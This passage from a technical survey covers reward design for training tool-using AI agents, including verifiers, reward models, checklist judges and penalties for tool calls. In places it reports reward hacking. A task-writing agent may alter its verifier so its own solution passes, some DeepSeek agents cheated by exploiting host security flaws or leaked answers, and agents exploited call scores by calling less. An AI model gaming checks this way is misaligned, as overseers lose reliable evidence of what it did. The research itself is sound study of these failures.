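Two details of the original experiment may explain this. Wang and colleagues had every model reach its tools through two general-purpose commands, one to list the tools and one to call them. The untrained 8B model scored about 60% on BFCL's simpler questions in that format, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 84% for it on single-turn questions, so part of the original gain may have come from learning the format. Wang and colleagues also trained the agents with only the last few turns in view. When they gave the trained 4B model the full history instead, its τ²-bench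 score fell from 22.57% to 9.35%.

Simulated tools can still produce useful demonstrations. Castellani and colleagues further trained three small Qwen3 models on another model's runs with SynthTools, and all three improved on every benchmark tested. The 4B model rose from 76.1% to 81.3% on API-Bank. The comparison models had no further training, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the simulated results.

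### Combining the final state with the calls

Many useful calls only read data, so a check on the database cannot tell whether the agent made them. For this reason, Xu and colleagues combined a state check with a comparison of calls:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{calls}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{calls}}$ measures how well the agent's calls match a recorded solution, ignoring arguments that make no difference, such as the maximum number of results to return. $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes needlessly long runs. Of the five values of $\alpha$ tested, 0.5 gave the highest BFCL score, 41.38%. Using only the calls or only the state gave lower scores.

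With 85 programmed environments, SFT followed by RL raised the 8B model's average over four benchmarks from 29.23% to 33.40%. On MCP-Atlas, which uses real Model Context Protocol servers, its pass rate rose from 5.15% to 8.25% after SFT and to 13.75% after RL. But its score on τ²-bench's telecom tasks fell from 21.93% to 13.16%. RL without SFT first also lowered its overall τ²-bench score, from 32.33% to 29.08%.

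### DeepSeek's tasks and how it checks them

The trip-planning tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2 use a different outcome check, which doesn't require a single correct state. To create a task, an agent collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions, and writes tools for looking them up. It then proposes a task with two Python functions, one that solves the task using only the tools and one that verifies the solution. The agent revises the functions until the solution passes, then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

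In DeepSeek's example, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with limits on other spending that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such an itinerary takes a long search, but checking one is easy, and any itinerary that meets the conditions passes. However, the same agent writes both the solution and the verifier, and may alter the verifier to make its solution pass, so a pass does not prove that the verifier fits the traveller's request. DeepSeek also discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but it would keep a task whose verifier is too lenient.

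The final set had 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that generated them succeeded on 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 on 62%. To test whether the skills transfer, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had already had SFT and trained it with RL on these tasks alone. Its scores improved substantially on τ²-bench and on two benchmarks built on Model Context Protocol servers. The training had used no tools from any of the three. An earlier release, whose RL covered only search and coding, did not improve on these benchmarks. This is good evidence that practice with varied tools carries over to new ones, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

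For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) kept the training method standard and put most of its effort into the tasks. Each task consists of a problem, an environment and a verification system. DeepSeek checks whether the task is difficult enough and whether the three parts fit together without serious flaws, and it uses the results as rewards for training the model to write better tasks. Each time a task is used in a new round of RL, the new runs provide evidence for checking it again. Many of the general tasks use imitations of business software that DeepSeek's staff and partners had used with its models, including situations in which the model had failed.

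The coding tasks go through a more elaborate inspection, in which several agents attempt each task and a separate agent checks their runs for factual errors, mismatches between the request and the tests, and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent corrects the task and the inspection starts again. Some agents did cheat during training, by exploiting security flaws in the computers they ran on or finding leaked answers on a server that supplied software packages. DeepSeek credits its data and environments with essentially all of the model's gains from this stage of training, but that does not show how much the inspections contributed.

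### Running real tools during training

Chen, Uy and colleagues (2025), in *SpaceTools*, trained a vision model with real tools, such as programs that estimate depth or outline objects in an image. These tools change nothing in the world, so the model could call them as often as it liked. The tasks include judging whether an object fits in a space and locating objects. The reward depends only on the final answer. A multiple-choice answer earns 1 or 0, and a set of boxes drawn around objects earns

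$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \mathrm{IoU}(\hat{B}_i, B_j)$$

Here $\hat{B}_i$ are the model's $N$ boxes, $B_j$ are the correct ones, and IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. As written, the formula averages over the model's boxes only, so a model that marks one object perfectly and misses two others still gets the full reward. Chen and colleagues also tried a reward for correct formatting, but dropped it because it made no measurable difference.

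With more than ten tools to choose from, a model trained with RL from scratch rarely found a good combination. The researchers therefore first used RL to train a model with one tool, which points to objects. They combined its runs with successful runs by a stronger model that had all the tools, fine-tuned a fresh copy on the mixture, and then applied RL with every tool running.

On RoboSpatial, a benchmark of spatial questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 35.7% before training, 54.0% after RL without tools and 58.0% after SFT without tools. SpaceTools scored 16 points above the RL baseline and 12 above the SFT baseline, or about 70%. Chen and colleagues argue that SpaceTools benefits from running the tools during training, which lets it find better ways to query them and learn how far to trust them. The comparison cannot confirm this, because SpaceTools also had the tools during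 the test and had learned from a stronger model's runs. A fairer test would give both models the same tools and demonstrations but let only one call the tools during training.

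## Rewards from judges, checklists and reward models

The rewards described so far compare a run with something fixed in advance, such as a reference call, a final database or a known answer. Many requests have no such reference. Suppose the traveller asks which of four flights to Denver would suit someone who might have to cancel. A good agent could compare the fare rules, ask how late the cancellation might come, or recommend one flight and explain why. None of these responses changes the database or has to contain particular words. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists clarifying questions, a helpful tone and suggestions as further examples of behaviour that is hard to verify by rule.

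Rules written in prose are also hard to check automatically. An airline's policy may allow a cancellation only under certain conditions, and a program can't check those conditions until someone has coded each one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) adds that companies running real services usually have no target database state either, so they rely on a language model to read the transcript and decide whether the run succeeded.

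To score an agent's work, trainers can train a language model on pairs of better and worse tool calls, give it a checklist to fill in, or let it inspect files and query tools before it gives a verdict.

### Reward models trained on pairs of calls

Two research groups have given the name ToolRM to different reward models. At IBM, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, trained models that take the tool definitions, the conversation and a proposed call, and return a single number. To build the training pairs, they had 11 open-weight models answer requests from public datasets. They kept only the calls that differed from the reference call and paired each with that reference, which gave 180,000 pairs. Training maximizes

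$$\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is the definitions and conversation, $y^+$ the reference call, $y^-$ the other call, and $r$ the model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first call is better. For example, a difference of 2 means a probability of 0.88. The finished model can score a call without a reference, but its training labels still come from matching. If a call differed from the reference and would have worked just as well, the model learned to give it a lower score.

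In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) built the other ToolRM, which takes a conversation and two candidate replies, writes a critique and chooses one of the replies. Five language models wrote replies to conversations from seven datasets, and a program scored each reply from 0 to 1 against the reference. A reply with the wrong number of tool calls scores 0, and a call earns credit for its arguments only if it names the right tool. Any two replies with different scores can form a pair.

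In the flight example, a search with the wrong date scores 0.75, one with swapped cities scores 0.5, and a call to `book_flight` scores 0. This ToolRM can so learn which of two faulty calls is worse, whereas the IBM pairs always include the reference. Li and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 30,000 pairs, giving it a reward of 1 when it chose the higher-scoring reply. They had first tried to train a model to score single replies, but it reproduced the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

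To test reward models, Agarwal and colleagues created FC-RewardBench from BFCL's single-turn questions. Each of its 1,500 items pairs a correct tool call with an incorrect one. The most common errors are a wrong parameter value (650 items) and the wrong tool (403). Most general reward models, which learn from people's preferences between written answers, did poorly, although they had scored well on a general benchmark. Large language models asked to pick the better call were right more than 80% of the time. The 7B and 14B versions of IBM's ToolRM did even better.

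Li and colleagues considered the incorrect calls in FC-RewardBench too easy for strong models to spot. Their benchmark, TRBench-BFCL, adds multi-turn tasks and wrong answers from seven leading models. A model that chooses between two replies sees them in both orders and must pick the right one each time. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, compared with 50% for a model that scores each reply.

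| Model | Output | All tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Choice | 64.23% | 41.01% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Number | 70.23% | 59.80% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Number | 71.17% | 61.21% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, untrained | Choice | 57.59% | 33.54% |
| ToolRM, trained from the model above | Choice | 71.87% | 52.12% |

The general reward models score higher than Claude here, but the rules differed, so the table doesn't show that they are better judges. On multi-turn tasks, they scored only about 10 points above guessing. The last two rows can be compared fairly, and they show that training added 14 points overall and 19 on multi-turn tasks.

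Agarwal and colleagues also used their reward model to pick the best of 32 attempts by an agent. This raised a 0.6B model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.5% to 64.38%, slightly above a single attempt by a 32B model from the same family. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-8B improved from 26.38% to 31.50%, but an 8B model specialized in tool calling fell from 67% to 61.62%, so the reward model's choices were worse than the agent's first choice. They also used the scores to filter training data. Fine-tuning on the best-scoring half of 16,000 examples gave an average accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 61.0% for all the examples and 58.4% for a random half.

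### Scoring each call in a run

Both ToolRM groups tested their models by using them to select, filter or correct calls. Using the scores as rewards in RL is harder, because the agent can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used such scores in RL. Its reward model takes a run up to a tool result as input and estimates the probability that the call was good.

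DeepSeek-R1 produced the labels by reviewing complete runs and marking each call 0 or 1 on whether it was necessary for progress and whether its parameters were reasonable. The label is the product of the two marks, so a well-formed but pointless search gets 0. Training a reward model with 3 billion parameters took only 10,000 labelled search runs. During RL, the trainer added the reward model's scores to the reward for the final answer, at a weight of 0.05 or 0.01.

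Ma and colleagues tested this on search questions and mathematics, using two RL methods and two model sizes. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.2 points in all eight combinations. The marks for quality and necessity both mattered. An agent trained with quality alone made too many calls and had the lowest accuracy, while one trained with necessity alone made fewer calls. A 3B agent trained with another reward model, which scored whole runs, did worse than one rewarded only for its answer.

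When the trainer normalized the scores of all calls in a GRPO group together, the agent also learned to exploit them by making fewer calls. A call it never made could not lower its reward. Ma and colleagues then normalized the scores at each call position separately, so that first calls were compared only with other first calls. This raised accuracy from 41.18% to 42.47%.

### Checklists and rubrics

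A checklist, or rubric, states in words the kind of standards that a reward model hides in its weights, and different tasks can have different checklists. In CM2, GPT-5 reads a recorded conversation and writes several yes-or-no questions about what the assistant should do after each user message, for about $0.10 per conversation. In one conversation about a van, the payment turned out to exceed the user's $500 target, and one question is whether the assistant then proposes a cheaper option instead of writing a caption. That question has a pass condition, examples of failure, a pointer to the relevant passage and a weight of 0.2.

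During training, a judge model receives the run so far and the current checklist, and returns a yes or no for each item. With $L$ user messages in a run, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\, s_{t,c}$$

Here $s_{t,c}$ is 1 if the agent satisfies item $c$ after message $t$ and has already satisfied any items that $c$ depends on. The weights $w_{t,c}$ for each message add up to 1. Failing a strict item ends the run, because the next recorded user message might no longer make sense. As written, the formula averages only over the messages a run reached, so a run that ends early can score higher than one that gets further. A run that ends on the first message after failing one strict item with weight 0.2 scores 0.8, while a run that handles the first message perfectly and half of the second scores 0.75.

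Zhang and colleagues compared assigning this credit to the whole run, to the part after each user message, and to individual steps. Finer assignment gave faster progress at first, but training then collapsed earlier and more severely. They attribute the collapse to errors by the judge and the simulated tools, which average out better over a whole run. They therefore kept the detailed questions but gave each run a single reward.

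The table compares an 8B model trained this way with the same model after SFT. The last row shows the judge model, which also simulated the tools whenever the agent's call differed from the recorded one.

| Model | τ²-bench | BFCL multi-turn | BFCL web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT | 18.59% | 19.37% | 14.00% | 56.19 |
| Further SFT on the RL conversations | 18.36% | 26.75% | 13.50% | 55.32 |
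| RL with checklists | 26.76% | 36.50% | 27.50% | 68.20 |
| The judge model as an agent | 32.03% | 34.25% | 20.50% | 65.24 |

The trained agent scored higher than its own judge on three of the four tests. This is possible because answering a narrow question about a run can be easier than carrying out the task, and the questions came from GPT-5, a stronger model. RL with checklists beat more SFT on the same conversations, but none of the runs used RL with a different reward, so the experiment can't establish how much of the gain is due to the checklists.

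In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 synthetic tasks with the same airline and retail tools as τ²-bench. An 8B reasoning model improved from 32.00% to 41.39%, whereas SFT on those tasks reached only 32.81%. The score on telecom tasks, whose tools the training didn't cover, rose from 22.37% to 37.00%.

*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, April 2026), from the data company Scale, reported a similar gain after training a 14B model on 3,000 tasks with rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each rubric item using the tool calls and their outputs, and the reward was the share of essential items passed. On MCP-Atlas, the pass rate rose from 15.8% to 31.9% at a threshold of 0.50 and from 7.7% to 17.3% at 0.75. The trained model also repeated itself less and was more likely to stop when it had finished.

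Scale's rubrics mix items about the outcome with items about the process, such as making the right calls in the right order. Dumitru and colleagues argue that a pure outcome reward would give zero to the more than 85% of runs that don't fully solve the task, while a pure process reward would encourage the agent to follow the steps without solving the task. Like partial credit for reference calls, a rubric lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails. If four attempts pass three, two, two and one of five essential items, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The report doesn't test the argument for mixing the two, because it has no training run with a pure outcome or process reward. Scale also has an interest in the result, since it built the training data and invites enquiries about it.

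A reward equal to the share of criteria met can be too high when one mistake outweighs everything else. An agent that meets four of five criteria but buys a ticket without permission could still earn 0.8. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving zero to any run that includes a forbidden action. Otherwise, the reward is the average of the share of subgoals reached and the share of necessary questions put to the user. They take the subgoals from several successful runs by a stronger model, so the rubric allows different routes. A checklist based on a single recorded conversation is more likely to turn that assistant's choices into requirements.

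### Judges that gather evidence

A judge that reads only a transcript may lack the evidence it needs. If an agent has built a spreadsheet, the transcript may not show whether the formulas still work when someone changes a number. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a judge called Gandalf that can open the finished files, run code and query the same tools as the agent, but cannot change the agent's work. It receives the task, the agent's last message, the rubric and some general guidance. It marks each criterion as met or unmet, and gives its reasons and the evidence it checked.

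To measure accuracy, Dücker and colleagues collected human verdicts on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers judged every criterion and agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. A second, unpublished set has 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks such as sending messages and managing calendars. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts.

| Judge | Evidence | Banking | Personal assistant |
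|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The recorded run, including all calls and results | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Gandalf | Files and tools of its own choice | 9.2% | 5.3% |

Gandalf made the fewest errors in both settings, but gathering evidence isn't enough to make a judge accurate, since Agent-as-a-Judge also opens files and did worst on the banking tasks. Simply reading the run worked nearly as well as Gandalf on the personal-assistant tasks, probably because a sent message appears in the run as a call and its result. Archipelago's extracted text is less likely to show such an action. The most important factor seems to be whether the judge can see the evidence that a particular criterion depends on.

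Gandalf's advantage on the banking tasks was partly its lower cost. With Gemini 3 Flash, it cost $9.81 for all 24 tasks, compared with $46.73 for Archipelago, because Gandalf checks many criteria in one session and doesn't have to reread the files for each. Access to the agent's specialized tools had no detectable effect on accuracy, probably because the agent had already saved the data it retrieved and many criteria state the expected value. Guidance made Gandalf stricter but no more accurate overall. Formatting and figures that had to agree across files remained difficult to judge, with error rates of about 15% to 16%. Dücker and colleagues did not test whether a more accurate judge trains a better agent.

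### How far judges agree with people

Im measured what happens when a judge replaces a check on the final state. The study compared three ways of scoring 2,160 runs on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks: the benchmark's own scoring of the final database, GPT-4.1 mini reading the transcript, and a simple check on writes, meaning calls that change the database. The write check fails a run if the agent made a write when the task called for none, or made none when the task needed one.

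The judge matched τ²-bench's verdict on only 56.2% of the runs, and it passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark failed. The write check matched the benchmark on 76.1% of the runs and the judge on 78.2%. The judge passed one run in which the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's rules and ended the conversation politely.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs by hand, without seeing the automatic scores, to find out which verdicts were right. The agent had made a forbidden write in 11 of them. The table shows how the scorers did on this sample, with judges reading the full transcript. Agreement is with the hand labels on whether the agent handled the task correctly, and is weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

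| Scorer | Agreement with people | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the rules | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the rules | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's own scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 mini agreed with people barely more often than a judge that passed every run, which would have agreed 56.8% of the time. Nearly all of its errors were passing runs that should have failed. Giving it the airline's or shop's rules made almost no difference. The same rules made the stronger judge catch every forbidden write but also fail most of the correct runs.

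Judges can catch errors that the write check misses. The check detects that the agent made a booking, but not whether the date is right. People found 53 runs in which the agent's decision about writing was wrong, including writes with the wrong content or timing. GPT-5.6 Sol without the rules marked 34 of these as failures and the write check marked 24, but τ²-bench's scoring marked 40. No scorer was more accurate about whether the agent had followed the rules than assuming that every run complied, which would be right 68.8% of the time. The two people agreed on only 74.2% of the runs, even after discussing the criteria.

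These errors matter for training because they are consistent. GPT-4.1 mini repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so a majority vote over several readings, which Zhang and colleagues suggest for reducing noise in CM2, would not correct the errors. If one attempt properly refuses a cancellation and another carries it out, a lenient judge passes both, and GRPO gives the agent no training signal favoring the refusal. The strict judge may fail both attempts, which also leaves no signal.

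The evidence is limited to 11 forbidden writes and judges from one company, and each judge gave a single verdict on a whole run. A checklist item such as "the agent did not cancel the reservation" would direct the judge to the decisive call, if the checklist's writer had worked out that the rules forbade the cancellation. Im did not test judges combined with programmed checks. In the Agent World Model experiments described earlier, that combination worked better than either a judge or code alone.

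## Learning whether a call is worth making

A single run can't show whether a call made success more likely, because the agent either made the call or didn't. Suppose an agent looks up Denver's airport code, finds `DEN` and books the right flight. The model might have produced the right code without looking it up. A training signal for a call's usefulness therefore needs an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

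### Toolformer's filter

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, got such an estimate from ordinary web text. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, propose calls to five tools, including a calculator and a search engine. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a good place for a calculator call is just before "29%". A program ran each proposed call and measured the model's loss on the text that follows:

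$$L = -\sum_{j=0}^{4} w_j \log p(x_{i+j})$$

Here $x_i$ is the first token after the call, and the weights $w_j$ fall from 1/3 for that token to 1/15 for the fifth. The loss is lower when the model gives the real text a higher probability. The filter keeps a call if

$$\min(L_{\text{no call}},\ L_{\text{call without result}}) - L_{\text{call with result}} \geq \tau$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 1, two invented cases work out as follows:

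| No call | Call without result | Call with result | Reduction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Keep |
| 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Discard |

Both calls lower the loss by 1.8 compared with no call. A reduction of 1 multiplies the typical probability of the next few tokens by about 2.7. But in the second case, most of the improvement comes from the wording of the call, as when a search query already contains the answer.

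Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138 and the number of search examples from 207,241 to 13,944. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls inserted. On three tests of completing factual statements, the resulting model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points.

The filter needs text whose continuation already exists, and a new flight request has none. It also runs every candidate call, so using it to learn when to call `book_flight` could book unwanted flights. And it doesn't account for how slow or expensive a call is. Schick and colleagues set each tool's threshold to keep enough examples, so a slow or expensive tool would not automatically get a higher one.

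### When the gain covers the cost

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, include the cost explicitly. An agent should make a call when

$$R\,\big[P(\text{right} \mid \text{call}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{no call})\big] > \lambda\,\Delta C$$

$R$ is the reward for a right answer, $\Delta C$ is the extra time, tokens or money the call uses, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to $\Delta C$.

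Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a search has a weighted penalty of 0.05. If a traveller asks how long the flight from Boston to Denver usually takes, a model might be right 90% of the time from memory and 92% after a search. The gain of 0.02 is smaller than the penalty, so the model should answer directly. If the traveller asks which airline has the cheapest refundable seat on Friday, the model might be right 30% of the time by guessing and 92% after a search. The gain is 0.62, so the model should search. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone cannot determine whether the model should use it.

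When the reward depends only on the final answer, $\lambda$ is zero and any gain, even a hundredth of a percentage point, justifies a call. If every run that uses a tool loses $c$ from its reward, then in the simple model of RL described earlier, tool use grows only if tools raise the success rate by more than $c$, which is the same condition as the inequality above.

### How well models judge need and usefulness

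In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models' decisions about whether to call a tool with the results of calling and not calling it. They ran each question three times: without the tool, with a required call, and with the model free to choose. A model *needs* help if its answer without the tool is not good enough. The *utility* of the call is the score with the tool minus the score without it. The table shows factual scores on 500 requests to describe a person, place or other entity, with web search as the tool.

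| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides itself (search rate) | Better result for each question (search rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, although each would have done best by searching on about half the questions. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but on the wrong questions, and scored no higher than if it had never searched. The last column is too optimistic as a target because it uses the better of two results, chosen after both are known, and so includes some luck.

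Searching can also make answers worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, it improved 44% of the answers that needed help but worsened 32% of those that were already good.

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. A classifier for need was usually more accurate than asking the model whether it needed help, and using it to decide when to call a tool generally improved scores when calls were limited. Mistral's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the entity task but fell from 0.51 to 0.43 on arithmetic problems with a calculator, so a tool may not provide help even when the model needs it. Classifiers for utility brought little improvement. Need depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the tool will return and what the model will do with it.

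In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) found the utility of searching just as hard to predict. They had a model answer 1,632 questions repeatedly, with and without permission to search, to separate real differences between questions from random variation between runs. Searching raised the chance of a right answer by 5.7 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points across questions. Their predictors, which used the model's own forecasts and features of the question, explained less than 2% of that variance. Training on up to 1,100 questions from the same setup hardly helped.

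Even a signal that takes little compute may not be worth using. One rule had the model answer twice without searching, and search only if the answers disagreed. Compared with always searching, this saved 3,451 tokens per question but used 2,210 on the two trial answers, and accuracy fell by 1.87 points. At a price of 0.005 per thousand tokens, the rule did worse than always searching.

### Two proposed causes of overuse

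Zeng and colleagues attribute excessive tool calling to two causes, one of which is that models underestimate what they can do unaided. To measure this, they had models answer each maths problem 1,024 times without tools. When given a Python interpreter, Qwen3-8B called it an average of 2.2 times on problems it had nearly always solved without tools, but often made no calls on problems it had almost never solved.

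They also report that access to tools lowered accuracy on simple school maths problems from 93.2% to 86.4%, on average, for six leading models. The size of this drop is uncertain because the 93.2% apparently comes from the same attempts used to select the problems. A problem counted as simple if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools. Some problems will have qualified by luck, so the models would probably score lower on a second round of attempts even without tools.

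To correct the misjudgment, Zeng and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one recorded answer to another. They paired runs that used zero or one call with runs on the same problem that used many. This reduced calls by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and 82.8% for a 32B model, and raised average accuracy by one and three points respectively.

The other proposed cause is rewarding only the final answer. During RL with this reward, a 7B model's turns with tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. This fits the cost condition with a cost of zero, although the experiments cover only mathematics with a Python interpreter. Such a reward encourages calls only where they seem to improve the answer. In the vision experiment described earlier, it nearly eliminated calls by a model that did worse with its tools.

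### Blocking calls from outside

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to block calls that are unlikely to help. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for a vision agent with six tools, including a text reader and an object detector. They first asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Only 11.8% of the calls corrected a wrong answer, while 9.9% made a right answer wrong and 78.3% did not change whether the answer was right.

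ToolGate is a simple classifier that reads the run so far and the proposed call, then lets the call through or returns a message saying the call was skipped. In its training data, a call counts as worth making only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one and the run ended successfully. With ToolGate, the agent made 1.02 calls per task instead of 2.73. Token use fell by a third, and accuracy rose from 70.83% to 72.48%. These results come from a version trained on runs from the same benchmarks. A version trained on other data cut calls about as much and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.15%.

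Prompting the agent to be selective worked much worse. When Liu and colleagues told it to assess whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per task and its accuracy dropped to 60.0%. Telling it to use tools sparingly reduced calls only to 2.40 per task.

ToolGate's strict labels may count a necessary step as useless because it changes nothing by itself, such as cropping an image before reading a sign. The classifier may also be learning less about individual calls than its name would lead readers to expect. A version given only the agent's choice of tool reached 72.14% accuracy with 1.34 calls per task, which means much of the benefit came from blocking tools that rarely helped this agent.

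### Bonuses for calling

When an agent ignores its tools, some trainers add a bonus for using them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested this with a tool that zooms into part of an image. They define *call gain* as the share of questions that a model gets wrong without the tool and right after calling it. *Call harm* is the share it gets right without the tool and wrong after calling it.

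In one version of the training, a correct answer earned an extra 0.1 reward if the run included a tool call. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with the zoom tool, this bonus raised both call gain and call harm. The model called the tool more often both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't, and its success after a call improved only modestly. The bonus had little effect on Qwen3-VL, which had already been trained with the tool.

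The extra harm is unsurprising given the size of the bonus. A model that is right 90% of the time without the tool gets an average reward of 0.90. With the tool, it gets 1.1 for each right answer, so calling raises its average reward as long as it is right more than about 82% of the time. In this example, the bonus rewards a call that lowers accuracy by up to eight points. In the cost condition, the bonus acts as a negative cost.

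*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that a similar bonus pushed tool use towards 100% but improved accuracy only marginally. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the model made many redundant calls when any tool call in a run could earn a reward, but explored too little when only calls tied to the answer could.

Models sometimes call a tool too rarely. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed before and after RL, with and without the tool. They sampled 100 questions where the model had not called the tool and judged that it should have in 82. In the 99 where it had called the tool, it zoomed in on the wrong place 52 times, and 37 times it found the right place but still answered wrongly. A bonus for calling the tool can increase the number of attempts, but it gives no direct guidance on where to look.

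*ToolVision* (2026) targets the bonus more narrowly. Before RL, it compares the model's attempts with and without tools on every question. It then gives a bonus for successful tool use only on questions that the model tends to get right with tools and wrong without them. On other questions, the reward does not favor tool use. It penalizes calls beyond a limit on all questions.

### Penalties for calling

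To discourage unnecessary calls, Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a right answer. They applied this penalty while further training two models that had already been trained with RL on final answers. Across three maths benchmarks, the 7B model's average number of turns with calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and its average accuracy fell by about one point. The 32B model made calls in roughly 60% fewer turns, and its accuracy rose slightly. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the 7B model's accuracy dropped from 40.00% to 35.83%. It may have stopped making some calls it needed, although the benchmark is small.

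*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalizes only the calls that a judge model classifies as unnecessary, with a weight of 0.5. The judge receives the question, the type of tool and the input, and decides whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. This spares necessary calls if the judge is right, but its standard is a hypothetical competent model rather than the model being trained. Wu and colleagues' results show that one model may need a search where another does not.

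GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so the size of the penalty per call has no effect when every attempt succeeds. Suppose four attempts at a task are all correct and make one, one, three and five calls. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, their rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, and their advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. A penalty of 0.005 gives the same advantages.

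This can reverse the cost condition. Suppose a search raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90% and the penalty is only 0.005. In a group with two direct attempts and two that search, all four are right 52% of the time, and the direct attempts then get an advantage of +1 and the searches −1. In the remaining groups, where at least one attempt fails, the advantages usually favour searching, but not by enough to compensate. The average advantage over all groups is about +0.41 for answering directly and −0.41 for searching, so training would discourage searching even though its benefit is twenty times the penalty.

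Larger groups reduce the problem. Zeng and colleagues used 32 attempts per task. With 16 of each kind in this example, all would be right only about 0.5% of the time. Not dividing by the standard deviation also restores the intended size of the penalty.

### Keeping the calls that matter

The main objection to penalizing tool calls is that the easiest way for an agent to avoid the penalty is to stop calling tools. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC, an earlier method that rewards right answers more when they take fewer calls, lowered accuracy by as much as 14.2%. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) points out that a hard limit on calls cuts runs off in the middle, so one extra call can abruptly change the reward.

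One approach is to allow more calls on harder tasks. *Synthesize and Reward* penalizes only calls beyond a budget. The budget grows with the number of calls in the reference solution and includes some slack, without which the method also penalized legitimate searches for information on complex tasks. Removing the efficiency penalty lowered scores by about nine points across three benchmarks, so a well-chosen penalty can improve results as well as save money.

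Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, also set a budget for each task, and fix it before training. OTC instead compares each run with the shortest successful run in its group, so its standard tightens as the model makes fewer calls. In CARE-PO, a judge model reduces a recorded successful run to its essential steps. The number of steps becomes the budget $B$, and the facts found along the way form a checklist. The reward for a run is

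$$R = \big[c + (1-c)\,b\,E\big]\cdot\big[1 + 0.5\tanh(\gamma(1-u))\big], \qquad u = \frac{S}{B} + (1-E)$$

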